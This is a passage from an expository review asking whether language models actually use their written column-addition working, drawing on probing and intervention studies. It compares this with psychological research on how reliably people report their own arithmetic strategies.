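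The prompt listed the sum of every pair of letters, including c + e = dv for 9 + 6 = 15, so the models did not have to work out the code. It also included instructions to add from the right and carry, and two worked examples. The numbers had up to 20 digits.

| Model | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
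| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 99.16% | 55.99% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that models match familiar patterns rather than follow the rules of addition. The drop in accuracy when letters replace digits does show that much of the models' skill depends on familiar numerals. Training on one set of symbols also didn't improve addition with the other. After Qwen2.5 7B was trained on ordinary sums, its accuracy rose from 83% to 97% with digits but fell from 0.58% to zero with letters. Another copy, trained on letters, reached 31% with letters but could no longer add ordinary numbers at all.

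But the low scores don't show that the models couldn't follow the column method. A model that got one column in ten wrong would solve only about 12% of 20-digit sums. Tokenization may also have made the task harder, because it can group several letters into one token and hide the columns. Yan and colleagues did not give the letter sums to people, who would probably also make more mistakes than usual.

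Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model in the table to reason at length before answering, solved more than half of the letter sums. Training on reasoning also helped open models. Llama 3.3 70B solved 4% of the letter sums, while a Llama 70B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved 27%. These models seem to apply the rule more often when they work through the steps in text.

Yan and colleagues also found that some small models solved A + B but not B + A in up to about 20% of pairs. They take this as evidence that the models don't follow a rule. But a model that applies a rule but makes random mistakes would also show this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B solved only 43% of the sums, so if its mistakes had been completely random, it would have got exactly one of the two orders right in about half of all pairs.

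Models sometimes fail on sums written in unfamiliar symbols because they don't recognize the task as addition. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) replaced digits with words, so that "34825 + 6071 =" became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 always recognized that they had to do a sum. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek r1 sometimes did not, and o1 could answer the question about France instead. Such errors do not show how a model carries digits.

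### Reasoning, tools and newer models

The errors Bie and colleagues collected may not all come from the same process. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in text before they answer, and the researchers don't report which settings they used. If a model added the numbers in hidden reasoning, its mistakes would reflect that reasoning rather than a single forward pass. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B wrote their answers directly, so their errors are easier to interpret, but these models are much smaller and older.

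The reasoning setting can greatly affect accuracy. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026), models had to predict exactly what a computer program would print. Like long addition, this task required many exact steps in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 74.8% of the time with a high reasoning setting and 25.2% with reasoning off.

Models released in 2026 also make fewer arithmetic mistakes than those in the Google test. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 98.5% of four-digit multiplications without written reasoning. It solved all of them when the researchers included the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler text, which gave it more tokens to process but no information about the answer. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal online comparison updated in June 2026, tested models on multiplications of up to nine digits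 by nine. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got 35 out of 35, whereas no model had solved the hardest problem in May 2025.

Multiplying four-digit numbers involves more carrying than adding them, so the 2025 error rates are probably out of date. But these newer tests did not include long addition, and a lower error rate would not show whether the remaining mistakes still cluster around totals of 9 and 10.

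Tools remove most of the errors without changing how the model adds. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and its accuracy stayed close to 100% at lengths where the other models failed. It usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum. It still made occasional mistakes, either because it didn't use the program or because it copied the result incorrectly.

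## Does the written column working determine the answer?

A model that writes out its carries could follow the column method in its text even if it never computes a carry internally. But it could also write out the columns correctly and get its answer another way.

People who say that a model "uses" its working may mean any of three things:

- The model is right more often when it writes working.
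- The answer depends on the content of the working, so different working would lead to a different answer.
- Each written carry determines the next digit.

Evidence for one of these claims is not always evidence for the others. For example, irrelevant filler text helped GPT-5.5 multiply. An answer can also depend on the working as a whole even if some of the carries have no effect on it.

### Teaching models to write the columns

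Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters to write the column method in a "scratchpad" before answering. The models were trained on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned to do these sums, while models that wrote only the answer failed at every size. On numbers with nine or ten digits, longer than any in training, models with a scratchpad improved as they got larger, and models without one failed completely.

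Nye and colleagues suggest several reasons for the benefit. A scratchpad gives the model more forward passes for harder sums and lets it store partial results as text. It also keeps small errors from building up, because an internal value might drift to somewhere between 0 and 1, but the model has to write one digit or the other.

Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit in their tiny model. It learned three-digit addition perfectly from 2,000 examples when each one listed the digit and carry for every column, and from 1,000 when the steps were more detailed. It needed more than 4,000 when the answers were reversed and no working was shown.

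They then replaced the digits, the carries, or both in the training examples' working with random numbers, but kept the final answers correct. The model learned more slowly but still reached full accuracy with enough examples. It can't have got its answers from random steps, so it must have learned to add without them. A model trained on correct working might still use it, because correct steps, unlike random ones, help predict the answer.

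In another test, they replaced the first two digits each model wrote with random wrong ones while it was still writing the answer. The model that wrote from the right got the hundreds digit right 81.26% of the time and was never off by more than 1. It seems to have added the hundreds column correctly but sometimes taken the wrong carry from the altered digits. The model that wrote from the left got the units digit right only 49.88% of the time, although in the column method the units digit doesn't depend on any other digit of the answer.

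### Changing a written carry

Researchers can test whether a model uses a particular carry by changing it in the text and letting the model continue. The table shows what should happen in 347 + 286 if the model follows the altered carry.

| Column | Original working | Working with the first carry changed |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 6 = 13, write 3, carry 1 | 7 + 6 = 13, write 3, carry 0 |
| Tens | 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, write 3, carry 1 | 4 + 8 + 0 = 12, write 2, carry 1 |
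| Hundreds | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 |
| Answer | 633 | 623 |

If the model still answers 633, it either didn't use the changed working or corrected it. Any answer other than 633 or 623 suggests that the change merely disrupted the calculation.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, ran this kind of test on multiplication. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to write out long multiplication. It was nearly perfect with the written working but did poorly without it once both numbers had three digits. One problem included the step 8493 × 7 = 59451, where 3 × 7 = 21 gives a carry of 2. The researchers changed that carry to 4, which makes the next column 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65. The model then wrote 59471, as predicted.

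Some changes didn't have the predicted effect, most often because the model took a shortcut. When the model was multiplying 7967 by 1, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still gave 7967 as the result of the whole step, apparently because it had copied the number, as a person would. Some of the other failures were mistakes in copying or adding partial results, so a failed test doesn't always mean that the model ignored the altered number.

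Zhu and colleagues also removed all the words from the working, including "carry", and left only numbers and symbols. The model did about as well as before. They compare the written numbers to variables in a computer program, which store values for later steps. However, this model was trained on one fixed format, so it may rely on written numbers more than a general model does.

A model that rejects a carry altered by researchers might also still follow one it got wrong itself. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to detect and correct mistakes in written multiplication. Half of the mistakes they inserted into addition steps were close carry errors. Gemma 3 1B detected 83% of the inserted mistakes, but only 20% of those made by a copy of itself trained only on correct working. Qwen2.5-Math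 1.5B detected 78% of its copy's mistakes but corrected only 40%, and it repeated the mistake in a quarter of the cases where it failed.

### Partial results that appear during the working

A model might work out the answer while reading the question and then write the steps only because the format requires them. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested for this with problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote their working in a set format, which included B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, and then A = 6. The researchers trained probes for the values of A and B at every token and layer.

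Before Qwen2.5 7B began its working, the best probes identified B correctly 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9%. During the working, they identified both values almost perfectly, typically a few tokens before the model wrote them. Eight other models showed the same pattern. Qwen could presumably have added 2 and 3 while reading the question, but it seems to have done much of the calculation only when it reached that step.

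Kudo and colleagues then replaced some of the model's activations with those from a problem with a different answer. Replacing activations in the working often changed the final answer to the other problem's, while replacing those in the question had little effect. Each step depended mainly on the most recent equation containing the value it needed.

This is good evidence that the answer can depend on the content of the working, but every value was a single digit, so the models never had to carry. The prompt also included three worked examples in the required format, so the models had little chance to skip steps.

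### One model at three stages of training

Niall Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* examines the carries that language models write down when adding numbers. It uses Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model whose developers released a copy after each of three stages of training. In the imitation stage, the model learned from example answers. In the preference stage, it learned to favour better answers over worse ones. In the reward stage, it received rewards for answers that a program could check.

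Dalton gave each copy 384 sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, asking once for the answer alone and once for a step-by-step solution. The table covers only the sums for which the model finished both replies.

| Training stage | Sums | Answer only | With working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| Preference | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% |
| Reward | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only the gain after the reward stage was statistically significant, and it was not significantly larger than the gain after the imitation stage. Written working corrected 32 of the reward-stage model's answers but made 14 correct answers wrong. The table also leaves out many hard sums because this model often kept writing without finishing. It includes only 63 of the model's 128 six-digit sums.

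The models probably did not memorize the longer sums during these three stages. Dalton searched the public training data for 98 different sums of each length and found 76 of the two-digit sums, one four-digit sum (9999 + 1) and no six-digit sums. Familiar patterns like 9999 + 1 may explain why all three copies did best on sums with a carry through every column, each getting at least 96.8% of them right.

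Writing the answer from the right did not help. The reward-stage model got 85.9% of sums right in the usual order, but only 56.9% of a different set when it had to reverse the digits. Lee and colleagues trained their model on reversed answers from the start, while Olmo had learned mostly from ordinary text.

### Swapping the working

Dalton gave each copy working that another copy had written, to separate the quality of the working from the ability to use it. On 77 four- and six-digit sums, all three copies scored about the same when given the same working, and all did best with working from the reward stage. Later training seems to have improved the model's written working more than its ability to use working it was given.

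A second test used 100 shorter sums, with two or four digits, and only the imitation- and reward-stage copies.

| Model giving the answer | No working | Working from the imitation stage | Working from the reward stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation stage | 99% | 89% | 96% |
| Reward stage | 98% | 91% | 95% |

Both copies did best with no working, but their answers depended on the working they received. In ten cases, the imitation-stage copy had produced working that led to a wrong answer for a sum that both copies could solve without working. Given this working, the imitation-stage copy repeated the wrong answer all ten times. The reward-stage copy repeated it seven times and gave the right answer three times.

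However, the models may not have followed the carries in these ten cases. Working often includes the total before the formal answer, so the models could have copied it. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) cites evidence that models, especially small ones, tend to follow the stated answer when they read a solution. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a wrong number in the last of four steps cut Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on school word problems by 51.69%, compared with 14.64% for one in the second step. Copying would help explain the difference, because the number in the last step is often the answer. Dalton leaves open whether the models calculated from the working, checked it or took the answer from it.

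### Carries that probes can read but researchers can't control

Dalton also looked for carries in the models' activations. At the end of the question, probes identified the carry into a column 71.1% of the time in the imitation-stage copy and 73.8% in the reward-stage copy. Always guessing the more common value would have been right 57.3% of the time. Two-thirds of the way through the working, the probes were right 57.2% and 60.8% of the time, little or no better than guessing. The probes were trained on at most 192 sums, so they may have missed some information about carries.

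To find out whether the models used these internal carries, Dalton tried to change them in three ways:

1. Pushing the activations along the direction that the probes had found affected the answer no more than pushing them in random directions.
2. An automatic search learned which part of the activations to swap between two sums with different carries. On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the imitation-stage copy and 12.5% for the reward-stage copy, although it replaced about half of the dimensions in the activations.
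3. Replacing all the activations at the eight tokens just before a column's calculation never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

Dalton suggests that the carry might be spread over more of the network, or take a form that these methods can't isolate. The written text may also have interfered with the automatic search, because the working already included the carry and the model could have reread the original value from earlier tokens. The last method changed activations at layer 27 of 32, by which point the model may have finished using the carry.

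In one example, the model seemed to add a column's two digits before adding the carry. The working for that column included 6 + 8 + 1 = 15, where the 1 was the carry. Dalton translated the activations at layer 23, just before the 15, into approximate scores for possible next tokens. In all three copies of the model, 14, the sum without the carry, scored higher than 15. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case and the translation method was designed for an earlier copy of the model.

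### Hiding the carries in the text

Dalton had more success with the written carries. Dalton left the text unchanged but blocked the model's attention to chosen statements, so the model could not read them while writing the rest of its solution. The text was the working that the reward-stage copy had written for four-digit sums.

Hiding just the statement that added a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", changed the digit in that column only slightly more often than hiding a random statement. Dalton then also hid the preceding statement, which had produced the carry. The table shows how often the models still got the whole sum right.

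| What the model could not read | Imitation stage | Preference stage | Reward stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 92.9% | 78.6% | 92.9% |
| Two random statements | 89.3% | 71.4% | 78.6% |
| Both carry statements | 57.1% | 60.7% | 53.6% |

In the reward-stage copy, hiding both carry statements changed the digit in that column significantly more often than hiding two random statements. The difference was less certain in the imitation-stage copy, and the test included at most 51 sums. Hiding the carry statements also changed digits in other columns and made the models less likely to finish, so some of the effect may have come from general disruption.

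A separate test kept the working fixed and measured how much hiding one statement changed the model's predictions for later ones. In the reward-stage copy, the effect was about 65 times as large on the next statement as on statements eleven or more places away. Hiding a statement had a direct effect on the answer mainly when that statement was in the last fifth of the working. Early carries can still affect the answer indirectly, because each step can use the result of the one before it. Kudo and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which each step depended mainly on the latest equation containing the value it needed.

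### Why a used carry can look unused

Column working repeats itself. In the working for 347 + 286, the model can find the carry from the units in several places:

- the total in 7 + 6 = 13
- the words "carry 1"
- the 1 in 4 + 8 + 1
- the total of the tens column, which is 13 rather than 12
- the units digits in the question.

If the model normally reads "carry 1" but can use the 13 instead, hiding either one alone would make no difference. Testing one statement at a time would then suggest that the model used neither, although it needs at least one. Dalton's results fit this explanation, since hiding one carry statement had little effect and hiding both had a large effect.

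Even the answer digits contain information about the carries. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which studies models that can fill in the digits of a sum in any order, points out that a column's written digit and the two digits above it determine the next carry. For example, if the two digits add to 9, a written 0 means the column sends a carry, and a written 9 means it doesn't. In the tens column of 347 + 286, 4 + 8 = 12, so a written 3 shows that a 1 came in from the units and the total was 13. A model that writes its answer from the right therefore doesn't need to write the carries separately.

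Changing a carry in the text has a related problem. If researchers change "carry 1" to "carry 0" next to 7 + 6 = 13, the working contradicts itself. A model that still answers 633 may be using the working but taking the carry from the 13. One remedy is to change every copy of the number. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* does this with final answers, replacing every occurrence of the right answer in a solution with the same wrong number. But researchers can't remove every clue to a carry this way, because the question still contains the 7 and the 6.

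### When models settle on an answer early

If a model's answer is already fixed halfway through the working, the rest of the working can't determine it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that this often happens on easy questions. The study gave multiple-choice tests to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On general-knowledge questions, probes of the models' internal activations could often predict the final choice almost from the start, well before another model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' predictions improved more gradually as the model wrote. Stopping the models once the probes were confident shortened the text by up to 80% on the easier test and up to 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

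Boppana and colleagues also found that larger models' final choices were easier to predict at the start. These models probably knew more of the answers already. But choosing among four options is very different from producing every digit of a sum, and most of the easier questions needed recall rather than calculation.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied problems closer to arithmetic, including competition mathematics. They cut off a model's working after each sentence and made it answer. Often a single sentence took the model from uncertainty to its final answer, and the rest of the working hardly affected its confidence. Gemma 4 26B typically reached this point after 13–23% of its working, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43–68%.

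They then shifted some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's working by up to 5. When they changed 20% of the numbers before this point and left out everything after it, the model kept its answer in 61% of cases. When they changed 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95%. This comparison is slightly biased towards their account, because in the second case the model could still read the correct earlier working. The later text also had some effect, since the model gave a different answer 28% of the time when they changed half of the numbers in it.

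Scalena and colleagues left out problems that the models could solve without working. For the remaining problems, their results suggest that the early working determines the answer and that much of the rest is checking.

Dalton found a different pattern for addition. The models could answer many four- and six-digit sums correctly before the working began. They were much less accurate when Dalton interrupted the working soon after it started, and their accuracy recovered only near the end. Dalton counted a model as settled at a given point if it answered correctly then and at every later point tested. The models had settled in at most 18.8% of cases halfway through the working and in 40.0–84.4% by the end, depending on which copy had written the working and which was answering.

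Scalena and colleagues tracked the answer the model would eventually give, right or wrong, while Dalton counted only right answers. A model interrupted partway through a column may also give a partial result even if it could still work out the total.

The tasks also differ. In competition mathematics, a model can reach its answer early and spend the rest of the working checking it. In column addition, the working doesn't contain the whole answer until the last column, so a model that relies on the working can't settle on an answer much before then.

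### Short sums and long sums

A model that can add 36 and 59 in one forward pass doesn't need to write the carry. If researchers changed the carry in its working, it could still answer 95. It is less likely to answer correctly after such a change in a 20-digit sum.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that changing a written step affected the answer more often on harder tasks than on easier ones. They took solutions that had led to a right answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When they changed numbers or operations in solutions to school word problems, Gemma 2 9B gave a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time. It usually reached the right answer without mentioning the altered step. On a harder test of multi-step arithmetic, similar changes led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), inserting arithmetic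 mistakes into the steps of word problems lowered accuracy by 18% on average, with the largest drops in small models.

Neither these studies nor Dalton's directly compare short and long sums. An experiment could do so by changing the same written carry in sums of different lengths. The result might also depend on how the model was trained. Jia and Mu found that a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was generally less likely to follow altered steps, so current reasoning models may be better at rejecting a wrong carry.

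In longer sums, a model may also rely more on its working as a whole without relying much more on each written carry. A model that can't add two 20-digit numbers in one forward pass needs to write partial results, but it can still recover a single carry from the column to its right. In 347 + 286, it only has to work out that 7 + 6 is more than 9, and 17 more columns to the left wouldn't make this harder. Changing one written carry in a long sum might therefore have little effect on the answer, even if the model could not do the sum without its working.

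## Can people report how they added?

Someone who adds 36 and 59 in their head leaves no written working, so psychologists usually ask how they did it. The figures for how often adults recall small sums or count them out come largely from such answers. Two papers in *Psychological Review* give different reasons for trusting or distrusting these answers.

### Plausible reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In their view, people who explain their own behaviour usually name a cause that seems plausible, often one their culture has taught them to expect, rather than looking back at what happened in their minds. Such explanations are right when the real cause is also plausible.

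Richard Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The researchers measured each detail's actual influence by comparing the ratings of readers who had seen different versions. Other people, who had not read a file, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

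The table shows how well the readers' reports matched the real influences and the outsiders' guesses. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Quality rated | Reports and real influences | Reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, and the outsiders did just as well on it (0.98). Each correlation was calculated from only five details, so the values are imprecise, but the readers' reports always resembled the outsiders' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same theories about what influences people. They proposed a stricter test, in which a report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who knows the general situation.

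An adult who says "I carried the 1" after adding 36 and 59 would not pass this test, even if the report is true, because anyone who learned column addition at school could have guessed it.

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. But they warn against mistaking these results for the process. An acquaintance told them that he had recalled his mother's maiden name by thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This doesn't explain how he recalled his uncle's surname. Similarly, someone who remembers carrying a 1 may not know how they got from 6 + 9 to 15.

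### What people hold in working memory

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) defends the use of such reports with a model of memory. In this model, people can report what they are attending to, which they hold in a short-term memory with room for perhaps four familiar items. They can also report some of what they attended to earlier, if it reached long-term memory and they can retrieve it. They can only guess at steps they never attended to.

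Ericsson and Simon give the example of an adult who adds 3 and 4 by looking up the answer in long-term memory. The 3, the 4, the plus sign and the 7 may all pass through short-term memory, but the lookup itself leaves nothing to report. Multiplying 17 by 45 takes longer and leaves more to report. At different moments, short-term memory may hold the 3 carried when multiplying 45 by 7, the partial result 315, and the final answer 765.

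Practice reduces what people can report. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a computer program that has been compiled, meaning translated in advance into a form the machine can run directly. It typically runs about ten times faster, but its intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory. A beginner may therefore be able to describe steps that an expert can't.

They also argue that much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from questions that people could not have answered from memory. Some questions asked why a person had behaved differently from people in another group, a comparison the person had never made. Others were asked too late, or were easy to answer with a plausible guess.

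In one of the disputed experiments, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier gave a hint by setting a cord in motion, and many people who then solved the problem did not mention the hint. Ericsson and Simon point out that these people said the solution came to them in a single step. Everyone who described more than one step mentioned the hint.

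### What each view predicts about a sum

Neither paper works through the main ways of adding, but their arguments lead to fairly clear predictions.

| What the person did | Ericsson and Simon | Nisbett and Wilson |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled 3 + 4 | Can report the answer but not how it came to mind | Will probably say that it "just came to me" |
| Counted on from 6 to solve 6 + 2 | Can report the counting if asked at once, unless practice has made it automatic | Will report counting if they noticed the number words or their fingers, or if it seems a likely method |
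| Added 36 and 59 in columns | Can report the 15 and the carry if they attended to them | Will usually report columns correctly, because schools teach this method |

The two views differ little in these cases, but more when someone uses a method that an observer would not expect. Suppose an adult solves 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1. According to Ericsson and Simon, an immediate report should mention the 60 or the 96, because the person had to hold both in mind. If people instead choose the most plausible explanation, as Nisbett and Wilson suggest, some who used this shortcut should say that they added column by column.

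Even then, Nisbett and Wilson could count a correct mention of 96 as knowledge of an intermediate result. The practical question for addition is therefore how often people notice and remember enough of these results to identify the method.

### Where reports match behaviour

Some of the best evidence for trusting reports comes from Siegler's 1987 study, in which children's solution times closely followed the size of the smaller number only when they said they had counted on from the larger one. Most of the children used several methods, so an observer who knew only the sum could not have determined which one a child had used on a particular trial, even if they had guessed that children count more often on harder sums.

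The children might have inferred their method from how long they had taken. A child who noticed a long pause could have concluded that they had been counting. This would explain why the trials they described as counting were slower, but not why the times correlated so closely with the smaller number.

In *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory in Early Mental Arithmetic*, a 2008 study of simple addition, 59 second and third graders, 20 of them low achievers, reported their methods while observers made their own judgments. Agreement between children and observers was 0.948, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is strong evidence that the reports are accurate when children count aloud or on their fingers, but weaker evidence when they sit silently, because a child who counts without moving can look just like one who recalls the answer. *Third graders’ verbal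 reports of multiplication strategy use* found that 106 Dutch children's reports of how they multiplied largely fitted known patterns of speed and error.

Brain activity can help with the silent cases. In *Neurophysiological Evidence for the Validity of Verbal Strategy Reports in Mental Arithmetic* (2011), Roland Grabner and Bert De Smedt recorded electrical activity from adults' scalps while they solved problems and reported their methods. When people said they had recalled an answer, their theta rhythm, a slow wave associated with memory retrieval, was stronger. When they said they had calculated, the faster alpha rhythm weakened more. The reports therefore matched differences in brain activity, but the trials that people described as recall could still include some very fast calculation.

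Mistry, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling latent cognitive, metacognitive, strategic, and affective processes underlying children’s problem-solving*, tried to infer children's methods without asking them. They built a statistical model of how 105 second and third graders solved arithmetic problems. In the model, a child starts by trying to recall the answer. If this takes too long, the child may switch to counting or to splitting the numbers. The model uses each child's answers and response times to estimate which method they used on each trial.

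They then compared these estimates with the methods the children had reported separately. The two matched closely across problems, with a correlation of 0.89. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, however, this is weak support for the reports, because most people could guess that children recall easy sums and work out hard ones.

The comparison for individual children is harder to pass by guessing, and the rank correlation was much weaker there, at 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. The children's reports were not very consistent either. Reports from the same child on two different sets of problems had a correlation of only 0.28, compared with −0.23 for reports from different children. The model therefore captured some real differences between children, but it can't be used to check whether a particular report was right.

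Reports also change with the conditions in which people add. Logie (2023), in *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, describes research in which people reported less counting and more recall when they checked sums while doing a second task than when they only checked sums. This makes sense if the second task used up working memory that they needed for counting. If they had been reporting whatever method seemed plausible for each sum, the second task should have made less difference. Metcalfe (2010) also discusses how adults report counting and similar methods much more often when a sum appears in words, such as "six + seven", than in digits.

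### How asking changes the answer

The researcher's instructions can also change what people report. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling stories*, gave adults different instructions before asking them how they had solved simple arithmetic problems. Some instructions favoured recall and others favoured working the answer out. People reported using the favoured method more often, and their response times changed as well.

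The change in response times suggests that the instructions affected how people solved the problems, and that people were not only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Some of the reports may then have been accurate descriptions of a method that the experiment had encouraged. People may also have taken longer because they were watching themselves for something to report.

This makes it hard to say how often adults recall sums in ordinary life. Even the recall rate that LeFevre and colleagues reported may depend partly on how they explained the task. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* (2015) found that people's ratings of their methods predicted their arithmetic performance better than the other measures it tested, but it warns against comparing recall rates between studies with different instructions. It also cites evidence that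 reporting after every problem affects speed and accuracy more in less fluent people than in fluent people. Asking for reports could therefore exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

The effect can outlast the session. *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols* describes a study of 99 pupils aged 14, who answered the same number of questions on two occasions a week apart. 58 wrote down their answers and explanations, while 41 described their thinking aloud during and after each problem. The two groups used different mixes of strategies in the first session, and their choices also changed differently by the second. No group simply answered the questions, so the study can't show which format was closer to how the pupils would normally have worked.

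### Children who used a shortcut before they reported it

Instructions may bias reports, but people can also leave out a method they have just used. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, detected this in children by timing their answers to problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Adding and then subtracting takes much longer than noticing that the fives cancel out, so a child who answers 18 almost immediately has probably used the shortcut, whatever they say afterwards.

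Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, gives the details. Of 39 German second graders, 31 did not use the shortcut in the first session, and they continued with weekly sessions for a total of eight. In four of these sessions, one group solved only problems with a shortcut, while the other group also solved ordinary problems such as 18 + 5 − 7. The researchers filmed the children, timed them and asked after each problem how they had solved it. They classified the fast answers like this:

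| Time | Signs of calculating | What the child said | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds or less | None | Did not add or subtract | Shortcut |
| 4 seconds or less | None | Added and subtracted | Unconscious shortcut |

Almost 90% of the children used the unconscious shortcut before they first reported using the shortcut. Their solution times dropped abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three problems before a child's first unconscious shortcut to less than 3 seconds on the problem where it first appeared. In the group that saw only shortcut problems, children used the unconscious shortcut on 80% of the three trials just before they first reported the shortcut, compared with 9% of trials in the whole experiment.

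The children seemed to have the words to describe the shortcut, since most of them reported it within a few more problems. They may have thought they were supposed to calculate and been reluctant to admit that they hadn't. The study can't fully rule this out, because it infers unconscious use when a child answers quickly but doesn't report the shortcut. But if the children were hiding the shortcut, we would still need to explain why so many stopped hiding it soon after they started using it.

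Siegler and Roberto Araya later simulated the discovery with an extended version of SCADS, the program that had discovered how to count on from the larger number. In the new program, whether a child can describe a method depends on this product:

number of times used × average time it takes

The child can describe the method only once the product of its solution time and number of uses passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10. A calculation that takes 12 seconds passes it on the first use, but a shortcut that takes 3 seconds has to be used four times. The formula would explain why the children could describe slow calculations from the start and the shortcut only later. However, Siegler and Araya built the formula to reproduce these results, so the simulation doesn't provide independent evidence for it.

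The formula also fits Ericsson and Simon's view that fast processes leave little to report. But their model most naturally predicts that the children would say they didn't know how they got the answer. Instead, the children said they had added and subtracted, the kind of plausible but false explanation that Nisbett and Wilson describe. They had solved many earlier problems that way, so they may have been describing their usual method. A few of the children Siegler and Jenkins studied misreported their counting in a similar way.

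### When adults say they just knew

Adults usually say they recalled the answer to a sum such as 2 + 3. Barrouillet and Thevenot suggest that these adults may actually be counting. If so, their reports accurately describe their experience but are a poor guide to how they added.

Ericsson and Simon's account of practice makes this possible in principle. Young children need 410 milliseconds for each count, and if practice cut that to a tenth, each count would take about 41. In Barrouillet and Thevenot's study, adults' times rose by about 31 milliseconds for each extra unit in the total between 1 + 2 and 2 + 4. This is far too fast for silent counting in words, but the proposed process is an automatic movement along a mental number line.

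In 2016, Kim Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet repeated the study with 90 adults and all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. This time they also asked people how they had solved each sum, to identify the sums on which people knew they had counted or calculated. They expected people to report fast, automatic counting as recall. For the twelve sums of two different numbers no larger than 4, response times rose almost linearly with the total, as expected if people were counting.

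Yalin Chen and Jamie Campbell re-examined these results in 2018 and defended the view that people recall the answers. They found that some of the twelve sums clearly contradicted the counting model's predictions, and that response times did not distinguish sums with numbers up to 4 from slightly larger ones. They also showed that an existing model of recall predicted the times for the twelve sums very closely. In that model, a sum takes longer when similar sums and their answers compete with it in memory.

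If adults solve 2 + 3 with a general counting procedure, practising 2 + 3 should also make them faster at 2 + 4. Campbell and Beech found no such benefit in *No Generalization of Practice for Nonzero Simple Addition* (2014). This favours the view that adults recall the answers, although they have been adding small numbers for so long that a counting procedure might already be as fast as it can get.

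Asking people how they added can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them to say they just knew the answer. In 2007, Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol proposed a test that doesn't rely on reports. People add two numbers and then decide whether a third number is one of those two. Working out a sum takes time and fills working memory with partial results, so it should make the original numbers harder to recognize than recalling the answer does. Metcalfe discusses the objection that people are also slower to switch to a new task after a difficult one. Slow recognition may therefore show only that the sum was hard.

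For now, recall seems the better explanation of how people do the smallest sums, because it accounts for the response times at least as well and also explains why practicing some sums doesn't help with others. People's reports add almost nothing to the evidence for this, which comes from response times and the effects of practice.

### Getting a useful report

Reports are most useful when the method has steps that take a second or more and pass through working memory, as counting and column addition usually do. Even then, a person who doesn't mention a carry may still have made one. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone's thinking is reliable "only for what it positively contains".

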